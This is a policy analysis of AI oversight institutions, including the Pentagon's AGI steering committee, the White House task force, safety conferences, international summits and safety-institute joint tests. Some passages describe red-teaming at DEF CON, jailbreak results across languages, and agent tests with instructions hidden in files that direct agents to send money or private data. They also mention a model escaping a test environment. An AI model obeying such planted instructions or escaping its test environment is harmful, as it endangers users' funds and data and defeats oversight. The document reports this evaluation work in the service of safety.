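Six years after the Defense Innovation Board asked for a steering committee, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defense secretary to establish one by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in July 2025, in U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025). The enacted name is vaguer, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still the committee's main subject. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes IBM's description of AGI as a hypothetical stage at which AI can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities on any task.

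The committee has two chairs, the deputy secretary of defense and the military's second-ranking officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other named members are:

- the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research and engineering, and intelligence
- the comptroller, who controls the budget
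- the chief digital and AI officer. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that this officer's organisation got a new name in November but kept its mission.

The committee's membership list leaves out DOT&E, the independent testing office, and the under secretary for policy, who has to approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The secretary can and should add both, since otherwise the committee will plan for advanced AI without the people who would have to test it or approve its use in weapons.

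The secretary can also add representatives of "innovation centers", and the law defines the surrounding "innovation ecosystem" to include private companies and universities. If a company or university representative had a vote, the committee could fall under the advisory committee law and have to open its meetings.

The law gives the committee six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, up to and including AGI.
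2. Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from agents and frontier models to brain-inspired computing, and the infrastructure they would need.
3. Assess where adversaries are taking military AI and whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect future commanders.
5. Write a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails against misuse, ways for people to override the AI, resource needs and measurable goals.
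6. Study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against it.

The first task could become outdated before the committee reports, because AI that was more advanced than any existing system when Congress passed the law in December 2025 may by then be an ordinary commercial product. A policy tied to particular abilities, such as running a cyberattack unaided, would stay relevant longer than one tied to whatever is more advanced than current systems.

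The committee must meet at least every three months. Its report is due to the congressional defence committees on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The section provides no staff or budget and expires on 31 December 2027.

Programmes in the Pentagon compete fiercely for senior leaders' time, and Basumallik and colleagues argue that a committee with a deadline could make AGI a higher priority. They point out that the department has used such committees to spur work on software modernisation and autonomous systems. The committee's membership supports this argument, because its members control budgets, purchases and training, and it has the chief AI officer meeting with the deputy secretary again. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the committee among its gains in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

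The committee may also become a formality, because it can fulfil its procedural duties with three or four meetings and one document. Members without spare time or staff will be tempted to send subordinates, who, as Basumallik and colleagues warn, may write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements. It will matter a great deal which office lends the drafters, and the obvious candidate is the chief AI office, which has been under orders since January 2026 to deploy AI as fast as possible.

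Nothing made public by early December 2026 shows whether the secretary has established the committee or whether it has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no sign of either as of 30 June, and there appears to have been no announcement since. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the committee does not exist or has not met.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggest questions for the committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The questions include whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one country gains a lasting lead, and how well the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from signs such as power use and chip shipments. These questions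 are useful because their answers would change what the Pentagon buys and watches. But all six of Banks's topics concern China, so a committee that followed the letter closely could neglect the Pentagon's own guardrails.

On balance, the committee looks more likely to be a formality, mainly because nobody works for it full time. The deputy secretary could easily fix that by assigning a director and half a dozen analysts from several offices, without asking Congress for anything. Congress could also require a briefing after each milestone, as it did for the section 1533 team. The 11 months between the report and the committee's end are most at risk, because the law requires no product during that time, which is also when the members would have to put their strategy into practice.

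The January report will be the first real evidence of what the committee has done. A serious report would name the officials responsible for each measure, give its funding and dates, and cover the models and incidents of 2026. If the report contains nothing new since 2025, the committee has probably not done much.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after AI company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperating with the companies rather than regulating them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology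 officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due.

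Unlike the Pentagon committee, the Super Intelligence Force has named the people responsible for its work. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, while Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

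As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael already supervises the Pentagon's chief AI office and runs the board that removes obstacles to deploying AI. He will now also receive the industry's reports of problems. If an incident gave grounds for slowing down a model the Pentagon uses, it would be reported to an official with strong reasons to keep that model running.

All four leaders are federal officials, so the task force can meet in private. The public may learn more from the outside advice the task force has requested. It is commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use work, and risks in "model control and accountability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) gives the council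 up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, with two White House officials as co-chairs. Because the council advises the president, he would have to tell Congress within a year how he will respond to any public report from it. A year is much longer than the task force's 120 days, but the Pentagon's own boards are not guaranteed any response.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may also let company leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The task force's four officials have other full-time jobs and cannot write such standards in four months, so handing the work back to industry is understandably tempting. Before the organisation starts, they would at least need to decide who checks its work.

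### A panel with formal powers: the EU's scientific panel

None of these American bodies can start an official inquiry into a company. The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act comes closer to having that power. The Commission selects up to 60 independent experts for the panel, who serve renewable two-year terms and advise the AI Office on general-purpose models.

The main power of the EU AI Act's scientific panel is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which is a reasoned warning about a model. It can do this when it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or classify it as carrying systemic risk, which brings heavier duties for the developer. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer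 when the panel's work requires it. The UN's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, can only publish assessments.

The Act says that the Commission "may" act on an alert, so the panel can prompt an investigation but cannot compel one. The panel still has more power than the Defense Innovation Board ever had, because each alert puts a dated, reasoned warning on file with an office that can fine the developer.

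This power comes with strict rules on membership. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish a declaration of interests. These rules would have excluded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who all sat on the Homeland Security board. The panel may therefore know less about what happens inside AI companies, and it depends on the Commission's willingness to ask them.

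## Running a recurring conference on AI safety

The Defense Innovation Board made twelve recommendations in its 2019 report. The last was that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, hold a yearly conference to help it keep up with rapid advances. Speakers from inside and outside the Defense Department would examine "the ethics embedded in AI safety, security, and robustness". Michael McQuade, the board member who presented the report, ranked this recommendation among the four most important, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. The board did not specify whether the sessions would be open, what participants would produce or who would act on it.

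### What the Pentagon held instead

The Pentagon seems never to have held that conference. It has held other large AI meetings, most of them about adopting AI faster.

The first was an online symposium in September 2020. JAIC's *Making AI Real* (2020) reports more than 3,000 attendees and more than 100 exhibition booths, but JAIC's year-end review puts attendance at more than 2,300 and calls the event the "first annual" symposium. General John Hyten, then the military's second-ranking officer, told the audience that speed was "the critical piece in this entire process". Katharina McFarland, a member of the National Security Commission on AI, urged them to put ethics and safety at the core of their work. A week later, JAIC held a meeting on ethical principles with defence officials from 13 nations.

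| Meeting | Audience | Main subject | Attention to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD AI Symposium, September 2020 | Online, thousands | Adopting AI and working with industry | Appeals from speakers |
| Digital and AI Symposium, June 2022 | Online | Speeding up the use of data and AI | Little sign of it in the announcement |
| Advantage DoD, February 2024 | Government, industry, universities | Language models, data, talent | Sessions on responsible AI; a classified day on adversarial AI |
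| Responsible AI in Defense Forum, October 2024 | Invited guests, including allies | Putting responsible AI into practice | The main subject |
| Joint industry day, January 2025 | Government and suppliers | Scaling up AI products quickly | Little sign of it |
| AI hackathon, June 2026 | Troops and technology companies | Building working software | Little sign of it |

The October 2024 forum came closest to what the board wanted. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the center's successor, hosted the three-day event in Reston, Virginia. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) describes sessions on the risks of frontier models, autonomy and the office's toolkit for responsible AI. On the first day, officials from a 16-nation defence partnership worked through tabletop exercises in private. It was their first in-person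 meeting after three years of virtual ones, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024).

There appears to have been no second forum. The partnership met again in June 2025, but that meeting was about AI use cases, under the theme "From Identification to Impact" (CDAO, 2025).

Regular meetings inside the Pentagon lapsed at about the same time. Oliverio, citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had left no time to organise meetings. The gap also spans a change of administration, so workload may not be the whole explanation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the CDAO define how often the council meets and who is responsible for what.

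A founder who wants a conference to last could apply the same remedy by writing its host, its month and a small budget line into a directive or a statute. No official was ever required to carry out the board's recommendation, and the office it named ceased to exist in 2022.

### What a meeting adds to a testing centre

A testing centre hears mostly from its own staff and the developers it works with. A conference lets it hear from people it would not otherwise hire or think to ask, such as a hospital engineer who has watched a model fail on night shifts. Some of them may later apply for jobs at the centre, which matters if the centre cannot match company pay.

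Testers can also compare results at the conference. CAISI's software repair scores, for example, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different test settings. A centre working alone can do little more than report such a discrepancy in a footnote. If five teams test the same model on the same tasks and compare their logs in person, they can find out which setting caused the difference.

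Hearing experts disagree is useful to officials, who otherwise tend to get a single agreed briefing. An official who watches two competent teams defend opposite interpretations of the same test learns how uncertain the result is. Most conferences miss this opportunity by filling panels with people who agree.

A recurring conference also gives offices a deadline. Offices that would otherwise let a benchmark or an incident review slip by six months will often finish it if their director has to present it on a fixed day.

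A conference cannot do the work of a centre, however. Its participants do not have weeks of secure access to an unreleased model or the authority to delay its release. It also cannot respond to an emergency. If the conference meets every October and testers find a dangerous jailbreak in November, waiting almost a year for the next session would be unreasonable.

### Whether once a year is enough

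Suppose a conference meets every October, and its papers are due in June and describe tests done in May. The results are five months old when the audience hears them and 17 months old just before the next meeting. If each leading developer releases a new generation of models every six months, the conference's newest findings will by then describe models almost three generations old.

An annual meeting is a poor place to learn what current models can do. It suits subjects that change more slowly, such as how to design a test, how to keep a model inside its test environment, or why last year's predictions were wrong. It also lets people repeat a measurement each year.

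The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, shows the value of repeating an event. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%. At the final a year later, they found 86% and repaired 68%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the tasks and computing budgets changed between rounds, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

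A host can shorten the delay by accepting short reports on new models until two weeks before the meeting, alongside reviewed papers. Quarterly two-hour online sessions would help more. The testers could exchange findings on new models there and keep the annual meeting for methods and decisions about the following year's work.

### Public testing at DEF CON

DEF CON is a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. In August 2023, with White House support, its AI Village and two partner organisations invited the public to attack language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. The organisers did not tell participants whose model they were attacking.

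The 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, or about eight each. If everyone used one full session, they did about 1,870 hours of testing, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. The event's strength was more the variety of its testers than the amount of testing, since few testing centres could assemble two thousand people with different languages, jobs and ideas of what counts as harm.

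The results were uneven. One student persuaded a model that nine plus ten is 21, which made a good news story but gave the developer little useful information. The more useful finding, in the organisers' full report of April 2024, was that the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary requests, such as asking a model to play a role, so a filter that blocked them would also block many innocent users. But the report came out eight months after the event, and several of the developers had released newer models by then.

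The 2024 event was narrower. Its organisers offered one open model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and asked participants to write up flaws as formal reports. A panel that included the model's safety staff judged the reports, paid cash for good ones and decided on changes to the model's documentation. The event had 495 participants, less than a quarter of the previous year's number, but their reports went to people who had agreed in advance to respond. A government can also pay outsiders to look for flaws without holding a conference. The Pentagon's AI office launched its first bounty for finding bias in language models in January 2024, according to CDAO's *News / Media*.

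A third exercise shows that a government that controls the results can leave them unpublished. In October 2024 NIST helped run a two-day red-teaming event at a security conference in Virginia. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had finished a report but never published it. People involved told WIRED that officials feared a clash with the incoming administration. The host could have made publication more likely by fixing the date before the event and giving all the teams the right to publish their own findings.

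### Confidential meetings in aviation

InfoShare, a closed event for the US airline industry, does almost the reverse of what DEF CON did. Twice a year, airline safety staff meet there with manufacturers and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot or safety manager describes something that went wrong, and competitors say whether it has happened to them. Participants agree to keep the details confidential, and the FAA agrees not to use what it hears to punish the airline.

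Three features turn discussion at these meetings into action. First, the FAA and the industry have run a shared database since 2007. More than 40 airlines contribute flight records and staff reports to it, so analysts can check whether an anecdote is part of a pattern. Second, when airlines submit safety information voluntarily, a law protects it from public disclosure. Third, a joint body of government and industry, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, picks remedies, gets airlines to adopt them and monitors the effect. The team set out in the late 1990s to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. Between 1998 and 2008 the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83%, though the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations.

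Pooling information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found in existing records that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody had used this data to change a route.

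The aviation model transfers only partly to AI. Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, and a crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so each benefits when its competitors are safe. AI developers build different models and can win customers when a rival has a public failure. They also lack an agreed list of reportable events, whereas people in aviation agree on what counts as a near miss.

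Still, developers make similar mistakes, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed in 2026. Regular closed meetings between the engineers who build such test environments might have exposed the weakness earlier. For participants to speak candidly, the host needs either an agency that cannot fine them or a written promise not to fine them from an agency that can. The public has to trust people it cannot watch in these meetings, so the host should publish at least how many incidents of each type participants discussed and the remedies they agreed on.

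### Singapore's technical conference

Singapore's government has used a conference to get researchers from rival countries to agree on what to study. In April 2025, while many of them were in the city for a large machine learning conference, the government brought together more than 100 participants from companies, universities and government institutes in 11 countries, including the United States and China.

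An expert committee drafted a list of research priorities and revised it after participants criticised it. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. It sorts the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that competitors would share out of self-interest, such as ways of measuring risk.

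Starting from a draft is the part of Singapore's meeting most worth copying, because a hundred people can find a document's mistakes in a day but could not write one in that time. Singapore also kept the subject technical, which avoided much of the diplomacy that slows summits between governments. The weakness is that the priorities are not binding and have no budgets or deadlines. A ministry running a similar meeting could improve on it by announcing beforehand how much research funding the priorities would receive.

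### Choosing a format

**Open or cleared audience.** The Pentagon's February 2024 symposium, Advantage DoD, used a sensible compromise. Most sessions ended on Thursday, and people with clearance stayed for a full classified day on adversarial AI, according to CSIAC's *Advantage DoD 2024*. The open days should come first, so that officials hear outsiders' objections before the classified discussions. If participants only exchange information and give their own views, the US advisory committee law generally does not apply. A host who asks them to adopt joint recommendations to a department should consult a lawyer first.

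**Papers or a shared exercise.** Papers take little work to arrange and reach people who could not attend, but authors choose what to submit and seldom write about tests that failed. A shared exercise removes much of that choice. The host could send ten teams the same model and the same 50 tasks six weeks ahead, then spend the first morning on the tasks where their scores differ most. Preparing this takes a few months of staff time. The exercise must also aim to find faults. At the June 2026 hackathon in San Diego, CDAO had troops and companies build software for "mission-critical challenges", which may be valuable but has a different purpose.

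**Vendor sponsorship.** Companies will readily pay for a safety conference, but a government can afford to refuse their money. At an assumed $1,000 a head, a meeting for 300 people costs $300,000, about 1.5% of the $19.5 million a year estimated earlier for a centre that does fifteen evaluations. Company engineers should attend and present. But a sponsor that pays for the dinner will expect a place on the programme, and an organiser who needs the same money next year will hesitate to invite the researcher who broke the sponsor's model.

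**Published proceedings.** The host should publish results as well as slides, because slides without the speaker's explanation are of little use to anyone who was absent. The Pentagon put 22 items from Advantage DoD online, but the listing that CDAO (2024) posted for the first day shows only 30 to 35 downloads for several of the sessions. The host should also deposit the papers with a library or university, because proceedings that exist only on a government website could be removed in a redesign. The Pentagon redesigned its AI office's website in November 2026, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the site now lists only two officials.

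The last session should produce at most about ten actions, each with a named person, a date and a description of what would count as finished. The next conference should open with that list, before any keynote. Actions on a long list are easily neglected. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan contained 64 efforts, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. An organiser has no authority over the people on the list, but most officials would be embarrassed to tell 300 colleagues that they had done nothing for a year.

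### Signs that a conference has become a trade show

Trade shows have a legitimate purpose, because a ministry has to tell suppliers what it needs and small firms have to meet buyers. CDAO's *Industry Days* openly serve that purpose. The danger is that a meeting founded to examine AI becomes a place to sell it, while officials still count it as oversight.

The change shows first in the programme, where sessions on "adopting" and "scaling" AI replace sessions on how it fails. Defense Advancement's *AI for Defense Summit 2026 Returns to Washington DC* advertises a commercially run summit about adoption and scaling. Its speakers include an OpenAI partnership manager who was previously a chief information officer at the Air Force's research laboratory. Before another 2026 summit, GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, expected the Pentagon's AI chief to discuss opportunities for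 industry and spending priorities within a $13.4 billion AI budget. Neither event claimed to be about safety, but a safety conference with a similar programme has lost its purpose.

Sales staff also replace the engineers who run tests, and the organisers stop inviting users who have had trouble with a product. After the conference, the organisers have no findings to report, so they publish the number of attendees and booths, and nobody mentions the actions agreed the year before.

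A minister deciding whether to keep funding a conference can check its programme in an afternoon. The most useful figure is the number of sessions in which speakers present a failure of their own organisation's system or test. Most speakers at InfoShare present such failures. If a safety conference has had no such session for two years, the money would be better spent on testers.

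## Working with other governments

Companies release frontier models to most of the world at once, but the centres that test them are national, and few governments have one. Governments try to make up for this through political summits, joint tests by their centres, and standing panels of experts.

### The AI summits

| Meeting | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No leading AI power that attended |
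| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 16 companies made separate commitments | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | US, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power |
| *Military:* The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
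| *Military:* Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the US | China |
| *Military:* A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | US, China |

The names of the summits changed with their agendas. Britain's AI Safety Summit, the first, focused on catastrophic risks, France's AI Action Summit on investment, and India's AI Impact Summit on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

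The Bletchley declaration imposed no duties. The governments there also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, which is still published. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company agreed to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The companies set their own limits, and no government checks whether they stay within them.

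Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance objected more broadly, warning that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A year later both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, even though the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could sign because the declaration was voluntary and contained no concrete commitments.

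### The military summits and NATO's review board

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on military AI, which most civilian meetings leave out. The first, in The Hague, produced a modest call to use military AI responsibly. The second, in Seoul, produced a more detailed "blueprint". China sent officials to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint, and gave little public explanation.

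In A Coruña, the organisers proposed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Only 35 countries signed, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while an adversary does not.

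The number of signatories fell as the texts became more specific. Three meetings are too few to establish a rule, and relations between the major powers also worsened over those years. But a host who wants both the United States and China to sign should expect to leave out most of the detail.

Members of an alliance can cooperate more closely because they already share equipment and secrets. In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which every ally can nominate an expert. The board's task was to turn NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI, which include reliability and traceability, into practical checks, starting with a certification standard due by the end of 2023. With a common standard, an ally buying a target-recognition system could rely partly on tests another ally had already run.

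Little of the board's finished work is public, and the board cannot stop an ally from deploying a system. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System about six months after setting out what it needed. NATO appears to have published no assessment of the purchase by the board, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board was involved. An ally that wants the board to have influence could propose that NATO buy no AI for targeting without the board's written opinion.

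### The network of institutes

The national institutes that test AI formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they signed a mission statement and that more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

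Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute became the network's coordinator. The British government said in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe the change as part of a wider trend.

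The narrower purpose probably helped keep the United States involved. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST reports that the preliminary consensus there reflected much of CAISI's work on automated tests. In its account of this work, NIST also mentions countering authoritarian influence, an aim that would make admitting China awkward.

### Three joint tests

The network's most useful products are its joint tests, which show how much results depend on who runs the test and in which language.

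In a pilot in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model's scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points between institutes. The three teams shared their code and logs, and found that the difference came from limits on answer length and from how their software extracted the final answer. After these problems were fixed, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one.

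On a reading test, the gap between the countries' scores was larger, although no one had made a mistake. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions to the model and scored it at 82.7, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If all three countries had set a legal threshold of 80 on that test, the model would have been above it only in the United States. Governments that want a common threshold therefore have to agree on the test procedure as well as the number.

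In the second exercise, published in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. Privacy was an exception, as both models protected it less well in English than in the best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

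One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team found that the request was legal in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. A translator would not have caught this problem, so tests of unlawful requests have to be checked against each country's law as well as its language.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, but the others used CAISI's published code for one of the benchmarks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of the exercise.

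Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as an email program. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people who knew the language then checked the same records.

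| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, average across languages | about 46% | about 23% |
| Lowest and highest language | about 33% and 57% | about 14% and 35% |

The stronger agent did somewhat better in English than in other languages, but the weaker one did not. The pass rates understate how safe the agents were, because an agent could fail an innocent task by being unable to use the tools, which happened in around 30% of innocent tasks in English. With 156 tasks and a single run, a gap of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks.

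Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human checkers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A testing centre that relies on automated scoring in a language its staff cannot read may pass unsafe agents without noticing.

UK AISI led the other strand, in which three institutes ran two open models on hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Neither model gained much from a budget above one million tokens per attempt, and going from five attempts to ten did not make the results noticeably more certain. A small centre could save a lot of computing by keeping to one million tokens and five attempts, but it would have to recheck those limits on stronger models, which may make better use of a larger budget.

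In all three exercises, the members chose models for what they could learn about testing. None of the exercises was meant to decide whether a model was safe to release, and the reports record no joint test of an unreleased frontier model. A government without its own access to such models therefore still depends on what the US or UK government chooses to share.

The work was also unevenly divided. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises. There is no record that Canada did either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. But an institute that only translates and annotates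 will find it hard to repeat the test alone when the next model comes out.

Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the third. The network has instead written down what it learned in its first guide to best practice, completed in July 2026 around the time of a meeting in Seoul, which is described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Institutes that took no part in the tests can use a guide, but it cannot reveal bugs in their code, so the members should keep running tests as well as writing guides.

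### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park is now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs it and writes it with independent researchers and a secretariat at UK AISI. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) can each nominate an expert to comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Because governments have no veto, they are not bound to accept the findings. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

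The first edition shows how quickly such a report goes out of date. Work on the text ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results before the report was published in January 2025.

The team concluded that AI moves too quickly for one publication a year. In October and November 2025 it issued two short "key updates", the first on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second on safeguards. The second full edition followed in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the break-ins of that summer, so a minister who relied on it in December would have missed the most important incidents of the year. Updates are a sensible remedy, but they would work better if certain events, such as a model escaping from a test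 environment, triggered them automatically.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Experts apply through an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applicants. The secretary-general proposes 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

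The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which voted against it with Paraguay, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can still study American models, but it has no right to see anything their developers keep private.

The panel writes one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. It can also issue short briefs on specific subjects and update the Assembly up to twice a year, so in principle it can roughly keep pace with new models. Its annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member, which the UN scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails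 for AI* (2026).

International reviews of AI research matter most to governments with no testing centre, which otherwise have to rely on what a developer or a rival tells them. The safety report and the UN panel review much the same research, but for different audiences. The report goes into more technical depth, while the panel has a mandate from nearly every country. The UN limited its panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so neither is much use to a defence ministry.

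### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year target

Governments made more promises in autumn 2026, after the summer's break-ins. On 21 September leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, though France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

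France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that the text remains open to new signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

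Some of the promises are more specific than those of earlier summits:

- Developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could sign without changing anything. On incidents, the signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help and what it would cover. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and it assigns nobody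 to check compliance.

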